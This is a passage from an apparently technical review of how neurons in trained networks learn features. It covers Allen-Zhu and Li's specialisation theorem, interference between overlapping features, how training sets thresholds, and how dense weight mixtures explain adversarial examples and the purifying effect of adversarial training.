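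The bound on β_ij gives a rough lower limit on the neuron's alignment with its feature. For d = 10,000, k is about 28 and each leftover component is at most about 0.0028 times the winning one, ignoring constants and the tiny powers of d. Ten thousand such components have a combined length of at most about 0.28 times the winning component, so the alignment is at least about 0.96. If k were 100, the square root of d, the leftover could be as long as the winning component, and the alignment could be as low as 0.71. More training does not remove this leftover, as a later section explains.

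The theorem does not guarantee that every neuron specialises. Most neurons start without an unusually large component, and the share that start with one tends to zero as d grows. The theorem also allows a neuron to learn two or more features, but their number is bounded by a constant.

The starting weights determine which feature a neuron learns, but they are very different from the final weights. With d = 10,000, a lucky neuron starts with an alignment of only about 0.043 with the feature it will learn. Allen-Zhu and Li found a similarly large change in two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-34, where most neurons' trained weights had a correlation of no more than about 0.2 with their starting weights. This confirms that the weights move a long way, but not that they move towards true features.

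In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) trained networks, mostly with 16 or 32 hidden neurons, to recognise whether all four variables in at least one of several groups are true. They knew which pattern of weights detects each group, so they could measure how close each neuron's starting weights were to each pattern. The patterns that training completed tended to start out nearly complete, but training also abandoned some that had started equally close, most often on neurons that carried several other patterns.

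They then deleted three quarters of the weights, reset the rest to their starting values and trained again. The same group often ended up on a different neuron. So in these small, crowded networks, the starting weights narrow down the outcome but don't determine which neuron learns which group, although deleting weights also changes how close each neuron starts to each pattern.

### How much depends on the assumptions

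The result depends most on the assumption that the thresholds rise on a set schedule. In ordinary training, gradient descent sets the thresholds along with the weights, and they need not rise at the right speed. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that the schedule imitates ordinary training. They measured a large image classifier and found that a smaller share of its neurons fired as training went on. They also state, without proof, that their analysis extends to trainable thresholds if the noise includes large enough spikes along individual features, because gradient descent then raises the thresholds to suppress the noise. For data with little noise, the theorem does not establish that trainable thresholds would rise enough to separate the features.

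Fixing the output weights at 1 is probably less important. It prevents a neuron from changing the sign of its effect, so about half of the neurons with an unusually large component are unusable because that component has the wrong sign. Trainable output weights might make some of them usable, but they would also let neurons grow at different speeds, which the proof does not cover.

The mirror-image pairs suit the symmetric data, in which flipping the sign of every strength flips the label. The cancellation that holds back the losing components relies on positive and negative strengths being equally common. Many real features are either present or absent and have no negative version, so data with such features would need a different argument.

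Independence between features matters for the same reason. Suppose half of the inputs that contain feature 1 also contain feature 2, with the same sign and strength, and both features push the label the same way. If a neuron fires for feature 1, feature 2 is then present in half of the inputs that activate it, and its component along feature 2 grows about half as fast as its component along feature 1. The neuron moves towards a mixture of the two features, even if it started with no component along feature 2.

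### Warm starts and fixed features

Earlier guarantees for neural sparse coding avoided the competition between features by assuming that training starts close to the true features. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015), in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, analysed a method close to Olshausen and Field's. It alternates between estimating the strengths z from the current dictionary and adjusting the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error. They proved that the error in each feature direction shrinks by a constant factor per step, down to about √(k/d), but their proof requires every estimated direction to start within a distance of order 1/log d of a true one. For d = 10,000, and taking the constant as 1, each estimated direction needs an alignment of about 0.994 with a true one before training begins, whereas a random direction has an alignment of about 0.01.

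Arora and colleagues use a separate procedure to get the starting point, and they say a neural circuit could also carry it out. Their result covers dictionaries that Allen-Zhu and Li's does not, including ones with more features than dimensions, as long as the features overlap only slightly. But it applies to a dictionary-learning algorithm, not to a network trained on labels from random weights.

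However, random weights do not guarantee that features form. When a network's output sums over a huge number of neurons, small changes in each neuron can change the output a lot. In the limit of infinite width, with the usual scaling of the output, the neurons keep their random directions and training only finds the best way to combine their fixed responses. Theorists call this the kernel regime because the network behaves like kernel regression, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) show in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* that a neuron's weights in this limit have the same distribution after training as before, so its alignment with features does not grow and no feature comes to dominate.

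Allen-Zhu and Li avoid the kernel regime by making the starting weights tiny. The weights have to grow many times over before they affect the output, and by then each neuron fires on a very different set of inputs than it did at the start.

High accuracy is not enough to tell which regime a network is in. Without noise, a linear rule or a kernel method can solve Allen-Zhu and Li's classification task perfectly. When the noise is as large as the signal, no linear rule or fixed-degree polynomial does meaningfully better than chance, so the network has to use its thresholds to filter out the noise.

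### Competition between neurons

In Allen-Zhu and Li's first phase, the features compete within each neuron, and the neurons barely affect each other because the network's output is close to zero. Networks in practice start with larger weights, so their neurons affect each other from the beginning, because they all learn from the same residual, the difference between the network's output and the correct answer.

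According to Göring and colleagues, this shared residual concentrates learning in a few neurons. A neuron that starts with better alignment receives larger updates and improves faster. As it improves, the residual shrinks for every neuron, and weight decay then dominates the updates of the less aligned neurons. Göring and colleagues trained a network of 512 ReLU neurons, using gradient descent with weight decay and added noise, to compute the product of four out of 35 inputs. Only 9 neurons became strongly correlated with the answer. Both layers were trainable, so this concentration does not depend on fixed output weights. But the 9 neurons had large weights on all four relevant inputs, so they had specialised in the task rather than in a single feature.

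The evidence for the mechanism is indirect. Göring and colleagues compared the trained networks with a simplified theory in which each neuron responds only to the average of the others. The theory predicted roughly when learning would begin but greatly underestimated how much the networks improved afterwards. When they extended the theory to include learning which inputs matter and relaxing the penalty on large weights for those inputs, its predictions closely matched the networks. The extended theory still has no direct interaction between neurons, so its success supports the idea that useful inputs reinforce themselves but is weaker evidence about whether leading neurons hold the others back.

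*Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2026) proves that neurons compete in this way in a related setting. The inputs are Gaussian, each label is the sum of a function applied along each of r perpendicular directions, and the starting weights have the standard size. The network first fits the average label, which fixes the sum of its neurons' squared weight lengths. After that, it can learn only by redistributing this total. Weight shifts from irrelevant directions into the space that the r directions span, and later from neurons that align with none of the r directions to neurons that align with one.

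The alignment step is another cubic race. If a is a neuron's alignment with its best direction, the leading part of their equation is da/dt ∝ a³(1 − a²), where the factor 1 − a² stops the growth at a = 1. This step takes time of order r, compared with roughly 1/r for fitting the average and 1 for finding the space, so separating individual directions is by far the slowest part of training.

Newly aligned neurons carry little weight at first. Let A be the weight on aligned neurons, in units of the amount the task requires, and let U be the weight on the others. Their ratio follows approximately

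d/dt log(U/A) = −κ(1 − A),

with κ a positive constant. Aligned neurons gain on the others as long as A is below 1. Weight decay keeps A slightly below 1 permanently, so U/A shrinks exponentially. Without weight decay the advantage fades as A approaches 1, and U/A falls only in proportion to 1/t.

The theorem requires r to be much smaller than d, roughly between log² d and log³ d, and applies to a version of gradient descent that is modified for a short interval. Unmodified gradient descent went through the same stages in a simulation with d = 100, r = 20 and 250 neurons. Zhou and colleagues also show that their network needs slightly more than d³ samples, whereas methods with a fixed kernel need more than any power of d.

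### How many examples the race needs

Allen-Zhu and Li assume that the number of examples is some unspecified power of d. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, find a sharp threshold. They let the number of samples n and the dimension d grow with the ratio n/d fixed. The inputs are Gaussian, the labels depend on a few hidden directions, and they train only the first-layer weights.

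The network begins to learn easy directions within a few steps, while its weights remain almost perpendicular to hard directions after any fixed number of steps. If the label depends on z_1 and z_2 and swapping them does not change it, the sum z_1 + z_2 is generally easy and the difference z_1 − z_2 is hard. The network therefore learns an equal mixture of the two features first and can separate them only later.

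Whether it ever does so depends on the curvature of the loss at the point that the early steps reach. If n/d is above the threshold, the loss curves downwards along a direction that overlaps with the hard ones, and gradient descent can escape along it. Below the threshold, no such direction exists. In one example, the label is the square of the input's component along a single hidden direction, and the network is a single neuron. The predicted threshold is about 6 samples per dimension, and simulations with up to 4,000 dimensions agreed with it. The best known efficient algorithm needs only 0.5 samples per dimension, about a twelfth as much data.

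Just above the threshold, the escape is slow. The neuron can fit its training examples increasingly well, without improving on new ones, long before it finds the hidden direction. In a run with 17.5 samples per dimension, the training error fell first. The error on new examples barely changed until the neuron's alignment with the hidden direction rose, and then it dropped. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

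Montanari and Wang prove the curvature result. They argue heuristically that the curvature controls what happens later in training, and their simulations support this. The threshold concerns whether the network finds the hard directions at all, and a network can find the space that two features span while each of its neurons still responds to both.

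## How do other active features disturb a neuron that has found its own?

Even when a neuron's weights have settled on feature j, its input still depends on everything else in x. Substituting x = Mz + noise into w·x gives

w·x = z_j (w·M_j) + Σ_{i≠j} z_i (w·M_i) + w·noise.

The first term is the signal from the neuron's own feature. The middle term is the interference from the other active features, each of which adds its strength times its overlap with the weights, w·M_i.

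If the features are perpendicular and w equals M_j exactly, every overlap in the middle term is zero, so other active features cause no interference, however many there are. Interference arises when the feature directions overlap, or when the weights keep small components along other features. Elhage and colleagues found such leftover components in small networks that compute absolute values, where many neurons had one large "primary" weight and one or more smaller "secondary" ones. Both sources affect the neuron's input in the same way, so a leftover weight of 0.05 on a perpendicular feature disturbs the neuron as much as a feature overlap of 0.05 does when the weights are exact.

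The interference grows with the overlaps and the number of active features, at a rate that depends on the signs of the overlaps. Ten features of strength 1, each with an overlap of +0.03, add 0.3 to the neuron's input. If the signs are random, the contributions partly cancel and typically leave about 0.1, because a sum of k terms with random signs grows as √k.

### From ten active features to 250

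Suppose the features point in random directions in d = 1,000 dimensions, and the neuron's weights equal its own feature direction. Every active feature has strength 1, there is no noise, and the threshold is 0.5. The cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√1000, or 0.03, in size and is equally likely to be positive or negative. With k other features active, the interference is the sum of k such cosines, which is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation √(k/d).

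The last column of the table assumes that the neuron's own feature is present in 1 per cent of inputs.

| Other features active | Standard deviation of interference | Chance of firing without its feature | Chance of firing with its feature | Share of firings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 1 in 3 million | nearly 100% | 0.003% |
| 25 | 0.16 | 0.08% | 99.9% | 7% |
| 50 | 0.22 | 1.3% | 98.7% | 56% |
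| 100 | 0.32 | 5.7% | 94% | 86% |
| 250 | 0.50 | 16% | 84% | 95% |

With 250 other features active, the neuron fires falsely when interference is at least one standard deviation above zero, which happens about one time in six. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 contain the neuron's feature, and the neuron fires on 84 of them. It also fires on about 1,570 of the other 9,900, so 95 per cent of its firings are false, even though its alignment is 1 and it is perfectly specialised by the definition given earlier. At 50 active features, the neuron misfires on barely 1 per cent of the inputs that lack its feature, but more than half of its firings are still false.

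The Gaussian approximation is very accurate here. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for random Gaussian feature directions, the interference on an absent feature is exactly Gaussian once the length of x is fixed, and that length varies little in 1,000 dimensions. The percentages are averages over random dictionaries, so a neuron in a particular dictionary can do better or worse.

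An error rate of one in three million is negligible for one neuron but not for a large layer. With a million features and one neuron for each, about one false firing occurs for every three inputs. By Li and colleagues' formula, applied to single features, a whole layer makes almost no errors above about 8k log D dimensions with the threshold at 0.5. For k = 10 and a million features, that is about 1,100 dimensions. Raising the threshold to about 0.7 halves this to about 550, because absent features vastly outnumber active ones and so need the wider margin.

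Errors can also cluster on a few inputs. Li and colleagues study a network with one unit for every pair of features, where each unit detects whether both features in its pair are active. An unusually large overlap between one feature and the input disturbs every unit that reads that feature. When k is very small compared with D, bringing the average number of errors to zero takes about twice as many dimensions as making every unit correct on almost all inputs, because a few bad inputs contribute many errors each.

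When a neuron misfires, the information about its feature may still be present. Shi and colleagues point out that sparse recovery can remain possible where a particular linear readout fails.

### What a threshold removes, and what it costs

A linear unit outputs w·x, which includes interference from other active features. Consider a layer of 10,000 linear units, one per feature, in 1,000 dimensions with ten features active. The 9,990 units whose features are absent each have an output of about 0.1 in magnitude. Their squared outputs total about 100, compared with about 10 for the units whose features are present. Multiplying the outputs by a constant does not help, because it changes both totals by the same factor.

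Better weights barely reduce the interference either. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) derives a lower limit on the average squared error of any linear readout that passes each feature's own strength through unchanged. With 10,000 features, 1,000 dimensions and ten features active at random, the typical error per unit is at least 0.095. Random directions give 0.1, so even an ideal arrangement would reduce the error by only 5 per cent.

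A threshold of 0.5 sets nearly all the small outputs to zero, leaving about one false firing per 300 inputs in this layer. Borobia and colleagues also give a condition under which no errors occur. Their condition assumes that active features have strength 1, no two features overlap by more than μ, and k features are active. A threshold of 0.5 then identifies all the active features correctly whenever kμ plus the largest noise contribution is below 0.5. With ten active features, no noise and overlaps of at most 0.04, the interference never exceeds 0.4, so the neuron's input is inexact but stays on the correct side of the threshold.

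A threshold high enough to block interference from other features can also make the neuron miss its own feature when the signal is weak. Suppose the neuron's own feature appears at strength 0.3 while ten others are active at strength 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the neuron detects its feature only about 2 per cent of the time, when interference adds at least 0.2. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 raises the detection rate to 84 per cent, but the neuron then also fires on about 2 per cent of the inputs that lack the feature. If the feature is present in 1 per cent of inputs, the neuron fires correctly 84 times and falsely about 225 times in every 10,000 inputs.

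No choice of weights and threshold entirely prevents this disturbance. As a feature's strength approaches zero, an input that contains it becomes identical to the same input without it. Borobia and colleagues prove that the guaranteed gap between the two cases then disappears for every dictionary, so any guarantee requires active features to have a minimum strength.

A ReLU keeps a neuron's output at zero when its feature is absent, but it does not remove interference when the feature is present and the neuron fires. The output is then the feature's strength plus the interference minus the threshold.

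### How training sets the threshold

In the previous section's theorem, the thresholds are raised on a fixed schedule. *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"* (Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) studies when gradient descent raises them by itself. Each input in its data contains one feature, with strength +λ or −λ, plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in every dimension. The network has to predict the feature's sign.

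In the simplest version, the features are built into the network, which has one neuron for the positive version of each feature and one for the negative version. All the positive neurons share an output weight a⁺, all the negative ones share a⁻, and all neurons share one bias, which is the negative of the threshold. Gradient descent trains only these three numbers, starting from a bias of zero. In the main experiment, d = 200, λ = 3 and there are 300 training examples.

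The bias hardly moved with learning rates of 0.000025 and 0.00025. With 0.0025 it dropped noticeably, while the loss rose and fell. Ahn and colleagues stopped each run when the learning rate times the number of steps reached 10, so the runs with larger rates did not train for longer. Accuracy on new examples increased with the learning rate.

With a bias of zero, a neuron whose feature is absent fires on noise half the time. Summed over all neurons, this firing adds nearly the same amount to the network's output on every input, an amount proportional to A = d(a⁺ + a⁻). This constant push towards one label increases the loss. Gradient descent can remove it by bringing A to zero or by lowering the bias until less noise gets through. A changes much faster than the bias because it combines the effects of all the neurons. If the learning rate is small, A therefore shrinks smoothly to zero, and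 the gradient on the bias disappears before the bias has moved far.

If the learning rate is large, A overshoots. Let η be the learning rate and g the average output of a neuron that receives only noise. Close to zero, each step multiplies A by approximately

1 − ηd²g²/2.

With a bias of zero, g² is 1/(2π), so this factor drops below −1 when η exceeds 8π/d². For example, at η = 10π/d² the factor is −1.5, so A changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step. Each step also lowers the bias a little, which shrinks g, and the oscillation stops once the factor is back above −1. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability, because the loss surface is about as sharply curved as it can be before steps of this size become unstable.

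For d = 200, the critical learning rate is about 0.00063, and the experiments showed a sharp change near that value. Ahn and colleagues prove the transition for a simplified model of early training that tracks only A and the bias. The final bias is of order 1/d² below the critical rate, but above it the bias stays clearly negative however large d is.

At a learning rate of 0.0025, the bound guarantees only that the threshold is at least 0.49, about half the standard deviation of the noise. At exactly 0.49, a neuron would still fire on 31 per cent of inputs that lack its feature, compared with 50 per cent at the start. The threshold could be higher, but the bound does not guarantee the nearly silent neurons that the ten-feature example needs.

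Ahn and colleagues also trained a network that had to find the features itself, with d = 100, 2,000 neurons and 20,000 examples, and a larger learning rate again lowered the bias further. They also used stochastic gradient descent to train ResNet-18, an image classifier, on all ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Larger learning rates lowered the average activation in its last convolutional layer. These results suggest that the effect is not confined to the three-number network, but they do not show whether the image classifier's neurons had specialised.

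All the artificial inputs each contain only one feature, so the thresholds in these experiments filter out noise rather than interference from other features. The same mechanism could plausibly filter out interference, since many small random contributions resemble Gaussian noise, but the theorem does not cover that case. Large learning rates may also be unnecessary when the noise has large spikes along individual features, since Allen-Zhu and Li expect thresholds to rise without a schedule in that case.

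Ahn and colleagues cite two later papers. Song and Yun (2023) extend the analysis to more complex models, and Dai and colleagues use the same sparse coding problem to study another training method, sharpness-aware minimisation. Ahn and colleagues leave open how a two-layer network learns unknown features and thresholds together from start to finish.

### Signs of filtering in language models

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for the effects of such thresholds in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. An idealised network that detects many word combinations with few neurons needs large input weights and large negative biases. The models' early layers showed this pattern much more strongly than the later ones. The early layers also contained neurons that responded both to "social security" and to many unrelated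 phrases. No single neuron identified the phrase reliably, but three of them responded to different unrelated phrases, so their sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination the researchers observed.

In a more recent test, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) perturbed a model's activations directly. They reasoned that a network that filters interference should react more to a change along one feature than to an equally large change spread over two. To estimate feature directions, they used pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then rotated an early-layer activation towards one direction or a mixture of two, and measured the change near the end of the model.

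Small rotations had almost no effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared larger rotations by fitting an exponent p, which is 2 if a mixture is as effective as a single direction and higher if it is less effective. The concept directions had a median p of 2.30 in Gemma-2-9B and gave similar results in five other models, while random directions stayed close to 2.

An exponent of 2.3 is only slightly above 2. If the model is equally sensitive to two directions, an even mixture has to be only about 5 per cent larger than a single-direction change to have the same effect. If the two directions had fully separate thresholds, the mixture would have to be 41 per cent larger. The estimated directions may be inaccurate, which would lower the measured exponent. In an artificial network with known features, the true directions gave exponents of 3 to 3.4, while directions with a cosine of about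 0.8 to the true ones gave only 2.3 to 2.6.

The experiment measures the whole model's response from an early layer onwards, so it cannot show that the thresholds of individual neurons cause the filtering. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also suggest other explanations for the insensitivity to small changes. For example, the model may have learned a general robustness, or it may pull unusual activations back towards familiar ones without treating features separately.

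### Overlapping features that never occur together

The calculation for random directions assumes that any set of features can be active together, but in real data some pairs almost never are. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives the example of marine biology and abstract algebra. Two such features can share a direction and interfere less than two that often appear in the same input, so the cosine between them is a poor measure of their interference.

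Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, published in September, define a measure that takes this into account. The effective interference between features i and j is

I_ij = (M_i·M_j) × E[z_i z_j],

where E denotes the average over all inputs. When strengths are non-negative, the average equals the fraction of inputs in which both features are active, multiplied by the average product of their strengths in those inputs. Suppose two features have a cosine of 0.5 and each appears at strength 1 in 1 per cent of inputs. If they always appear together, their effective interference is 0.005. If they appear independently, it is 0.00005, and if they never appear together, it is zero.

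Effective interference is an average, so it can be the same for two features that often occur together faintly and two that rarely occur together at full strength. The difference matters to a neuron with a threshold, because the faint contributions may never reach the threshold, while the strong ones cross it. Costa and Tolooshams therefore also report the overlap, the frequency and the average product of strengths separately.

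They apply the measure to sparse autoencoders, where the strengths are the outputs of the autoencoder's units. Most of their experiments use activations from layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 units. During training, the overlap between directions increased across the whole dictionary, while effective interference fell from an early peak. This fits their calculation that in a simple autoencoder, training pushes two directions apart only on inputs where both units are active.

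Interference can also help when features are correlated. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that the network can arrange such features so that interference reinforces the signal. If feature 2 overlaps with feature 1 by 0.3 and the two are usually active together, feature 2 raises the input of feature 1's neuron when that neuron should fire.

Input from other active features makes the neuron overestimate its own feature's strength, and a bias can correct this only on average. Suppose feature 2 is present, at strength 1, in 80 per cent of the inputs that contain feature 1, and adds 0.3 to the neuron's input each time. The average interference on those inputs is 0.24, so a bias of −0.24 cancels it. The neuron's output is then 0.06 too high when feature 2 is present and 0.24 too low when it is absent. In Costa and Tolooshams's autoencoders, the learned biases closely matched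 the values that would cancel the average interference.

Zero effective interference between two true features does not guarantee that their neurons stay silent when they should. If the features have a cosine of 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, feature 2 alone still makes feature 1's neuron fire falsely. In an autoencoder, both units would then be active, so the measured interference would no longer be zero. With a threshold of 0.6, feature 1's unit would stay silent and the measured interference would be zero.

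## Why do trained neurons keep a small share of every other feature?

Even a neuron that has clearly specialised keeps thousands of tiny weights on other features. The theorem described earlier limits how large these weights can be. Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that their average is of order k/d, give or take a very small power of d, so ordinary training really does leave something behind. If the leftover weights are all of similar size, and ignoring constants, a neuron specialised in feature j ends up with

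w ≈ M_j + (k/d) × (the sum of c_i M_i over all other features i),

where c_i is the coefficient of feature i in the rule that sets the label. The second part is a dense mixture, "dense" because it contains nearly every feature. With the earlier values of d = 10,000 and k = 28, the whole mixture is 0.28 times as long as the main part.

### How the mixture builds up

The mixture comes from a weak correlation between each feature and the label, which is the sign of c_1z_1 + … + c_dz_d. If every c_i is 1 and the 28 active features have the same strength, each active feature has the same sign as the label in about 57 per cent of the inputs that contain it, because it contributes to the sum.

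A gradient step moves a neuron's weights in the direction yx, averaged over the inputs on which the neuron fires. A neuron specialised in feature 1 fires on nearly all the inputs that contain feature 1, but on only 28 in 10,000 of the inputs that contain feature 7, the ones that also contain feature 1. Both features correlate equally well with the label, so the neuron's weight on feature 7 grows about 0.0028 times as fast as its weight on feature 1. This ratio is k/d, and weight decay leaves it unchanged.

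Allen-Zhu and Li track all the leftover weights at once through the neuron's component along the label direction, c_1M_1 + … + c_dM_d. Apart from noise and weight decay, each input on which the neuron fires changes this component in proportion to y(c_1z_1 + … + c_dz_d). Since y is the sign of the sum, the product is the sum's absolute value, so no input reduces the component. This argument doesn't depend on random initial weights. According to Allen-Zhu and Li, even neurons that start perfectly aligned with their features accumulate mixtures if ordinary training continues.

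More data would not prevent these mixtures, because the theorem holds even with unlimited examples. A network without mixtures would also fit the data, and Allen-Zhu and Li count it among the best solutions to the ordinary training objective. Gradient descent does not find it because each step makes whatever small change reduces the loss at that moment.

The mixture includes every feature only because the label in this setting depends on all of them about equally. If the label did not depend on a feature (c_i = 0), that feature would not correlate with the label, and by the same argument neurons would build up no weight on it.

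### Why the mixture matters only under attack

A natural input has a length of about 1 and contains about 28 features. The mixture adds k/d times the sum c_1z_1 + … + c_dz_d to the neuron's input. This sum is usually around 1, so the mixture adds about 0.003. The neuron's own feature adds at least 1/√k, or 0.19, whenever it is present. The mixture makes almost no difference on natural inputs, so ordinary training creates almost no pressure to remove it.

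An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the network answer wrongly. If an attacker adds a perturbation of length 0.1 along the label direction, each of the 10,000 features changes by 0.001. These changes all line up with the mixture, which has length 0.28, so the neuron's input shifts by 0.028. The perturbation is a tenth as long as a natural input, but it changes the mixture's contribution to the neuron's input about ten times as much as a natural input does.

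A shift of 0.028 is small next to 0.19 and would not silence the neuron, but the shifts add up across neurons because their mixtures all point the same way. About 28 neurons are active on any input (taking one neuron per feature), so the network's output shifts by about 28 × 0.028 = 0.8. The output is typically around 1, so a perturbation of length √d/k², or about 0.13, is enough to reverse the answer. Without the mixtures, the same perturbation would act only on the neurons' main weights and shift the output by about 0.04.

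Allen-Zhu and Li prove that such perturbations reduce the trained network's accuracy to nearly zero, although it classifies natural inputs almost perfectly. The result requires k to be larger than about d^(1/3), which is 22 when d = 10,000. Below that, the combined shifts from the active neurons are too small to change the network's classification.

The attack also works on networks the attacker has never seen, because the label direction depends only on the features and the labelling rule. Two networks that start from different random weights may assign features to neurons quite differently, but their neurons accumulate mixtures along the same direction, so the same perturbation makes both misclassify. This is how Allen-Zhu and Li explain the long-observed transfer of adversarial examples between separately trained networks.

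### Feature purification

Adversarial training is the standard defence. At each step, an algorithm perturbs the training inputs to increase the network's error, and the network trains on the perturbed inputs with their original labels. The mixtures cause errors during this training, so gradient descent reduces the mixtures.

Allen-Zhu and Li analyse adversarial training that starts from an ordinarily trained network. They prove that on the order of k²/η further steps, where η is the step size, make the network robust, on almost every input, to any perturbation shorter than about 1/√k. For d = 10,000 and k = 28, ignoring constants, that is about 800/η steps, compared with about 11,000/η for the ordinary training. The guarantee holds for training with the fast gradient method, which computes each perturbation with a single step along the gradient.

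Removing the mixture changes the weights very little. A mixture of length 0.28 makes up about 7 per cent of a neuron's squared length, and the cosine between the neuron's old and new weights is 0.96. Allen-Zhu and Li call this removal feature purification. In their account, adversarial training mostly cleans up the features that ordinary training has already found, and neither learns new robust features nor discards fragile ones. They prove that the weights move slightly and that the mixtures stop having an effect, but not that each neuron ends up exactly at M_j.

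The proven gain in robustness is small at realistic sizes. With constants set to one, perturbations of length 0.13 fool the ordinarily trained network and perturbations of length 0.19 fool the purified one. If k grows as d^0.36, the ratio between these lengths grows only as d^0.04. A linear classifier is much less robust than either network, since a perturbation of length about 1/√d, or 0.01, can fool it.

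*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing possible solutions instead of following the training process. It considers networks in which each neuron carries one or a few features with equal weight. Many of these networks come close to the lowest possible loss on natural inputs. Among those that also come close to the lowest loss under attack, only a vanishing share of neurons carry more than one feature.

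Thresholds explain why a neuron that mixes features is sensitive to small changes in the input. Suppose a neuron responds to features 1 and 2, and an input contains only feature 1. The neuron is already active, so a small change along feature 2 affects its output. If feature 2 had its own neuron, that neuron would be inactive on this input, and a small change would not push it over its threshold. This argument does not depend on how training proceeds, but it covers neurons that mix a few features equally, not neurons that keep small shares of thousands of other features.

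### Tests on image classifiers

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for purification in networks trained on CIFAR-10. In their main experiment, they chose one layer of a ResNet-34 at a time and trained in three stages. They first trained the whole network adversarially for 50 epochs (passes through the data). They then froze the layers below the chosen one, reset the chosen layer and everything above it to random weights, and trained those layers in the ordinary way. Finally, they trained those layers adversarially until accuracy matched the first stage's. The perturbations had a total length of at most 1, spread over the 3,072 numbers that make up an image.

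After the ordinary stage, the networks correctly classified more than 80 per cent of clean images but none of the attacked ones. This stage reduced accuracy under attack to zero even when all the frozen layers below came from a robust network. After the final stage, the networks correctly classified more than 65 per cent of clean images and more than 42 per cent of attacked ones. Yet for most neurons, the weights before and after the final stage had a correlation of about 0.8 or more, while the weights of different neurons were nearly uncorrelated.

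The weights may look more stable than they would after longer training, because Allen-Zhu and Li stopped the last stage as soon as accuracy had recovered. They note that with indefinite training, individual neurons might change a lot, and two could even swap places. Ordinary training is at least a good starting point, because in a separate comparison against four kinds of attack, ResNet-34 reached almost the same robust accuracy from ordinarily trained weights as from random ones, and its clean accuracy was about 1 to 2 points higher.

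They also tried to reconstruct 100 images from as few of the learned weight vectors as possible. This took fewer vectors with adversarially trained weights than with ordinarily trained ones. Reconstructing perturbations that fool an ordinary network took more vectors than reconstructing those that fool a robust one, as expected if attacks on ordinary networks are dense. These results are consistent with purification, but the photographs' true features are unknown, so the results cannot show that the part adversarial training removes is a sum of all the other features.

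Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, which purification alone does not explain. Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, accept the dense-mixture account and add that an adversarially trained network may never learn some features. Suppose each class has two features, and most of its images contain both while some contain only one. An ordinary network that has learned the first feature improves by learning the second, because it can then classify the images that contain only the second. Under attack, learning the second feature also adds an unpurified mixture, which the attacker can exploit on all the images that contain both features. If there are enough such images, learning the second feature increases the total error.

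Zhou and Pei show that this can happen, but not how often. Their worked example assumes that the new feature's mixture has a much larger effect than the old feature's. They also read k as the number of image classes, but Allen-Zhu and Li use it for the number of active features, so the sizes Zhou and Pei assume don't follow from the theorem.

Their remedy starts adversarial training from an ordinarily trained network and uses that network's predictions as the training labels. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under the hardest of five attacks from 44 to 52 per cent compared with standard adversarial training, with nearly the same clean accuracy. Leaving out either the starting weights or the predicted labels lowered accuracy by about one point on both clean and attacked images. So ordinary networks contain information that helps adversarial training, which is consistent with both papers, but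 we can't tell from accuracy which features a network has learned.

### Superposition as a rival explanation

A competing explanation is that adversarial examples come from the overlap between features in superposition. Elhage and colleagues found that small networks became more vulnerable to adversarial attack as they represented more features per dimension, though they hesitated to extend this finding to real models.

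As with the dense mixture, an attack can combine tiny changes to thousands of features into a much larger shift in the neuron's input. Suppose 10,000 features have random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and a neuron's weights equal its own feature's direction. Their overlap with any other feature averages about 0.025 in size. An attacker who can change every feature's strength by 0.001, choosing each sign to match the overlap, shifts the neuron's input by 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.025 = 0.25. Natural inputs rarely produce such a shift, because they contain few features and the signs of those features are unrelated to the overlaps.

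Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on networks whose overlaps they could measure. Each input lists evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. A linear layer compresses the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes, and a second layer computes a score for each class from the result. If w_s and w_t are the readout directions of the correct class and the attacker's target class, the best attack changes the evidence for every class in proportion to how much that class's direction overlaps with w_t − w_s.

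The attacks that a standard search algorithm found closely matched this prediction, with a cosine of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded.

Attack transfer depended on whether separately trained networks had arranged their features alike. Only 5 per cent of attacks transferred when the inputs' components were independent, because each network arranged its features differently, but 98 per cent transferred when correlations in the data strongly constrained the arrangement. In Allen-Zhu and Li's setting, the features are independent, but attacks still transfer because the networks share a labelling rule.

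Stevinson and colleagues also inserted a narrow layer before the output of image classifiers. When this layer had 2 dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the overlaps between class directions predicted how attacks affected the other classes' scores, with a correlation of 0.89. With 10 dimensions, which give each class room for its own direction, the correlation fell to 0.16. Overlap between classes therefore explains much more of the structure of attacks when the network is tightly compressed.

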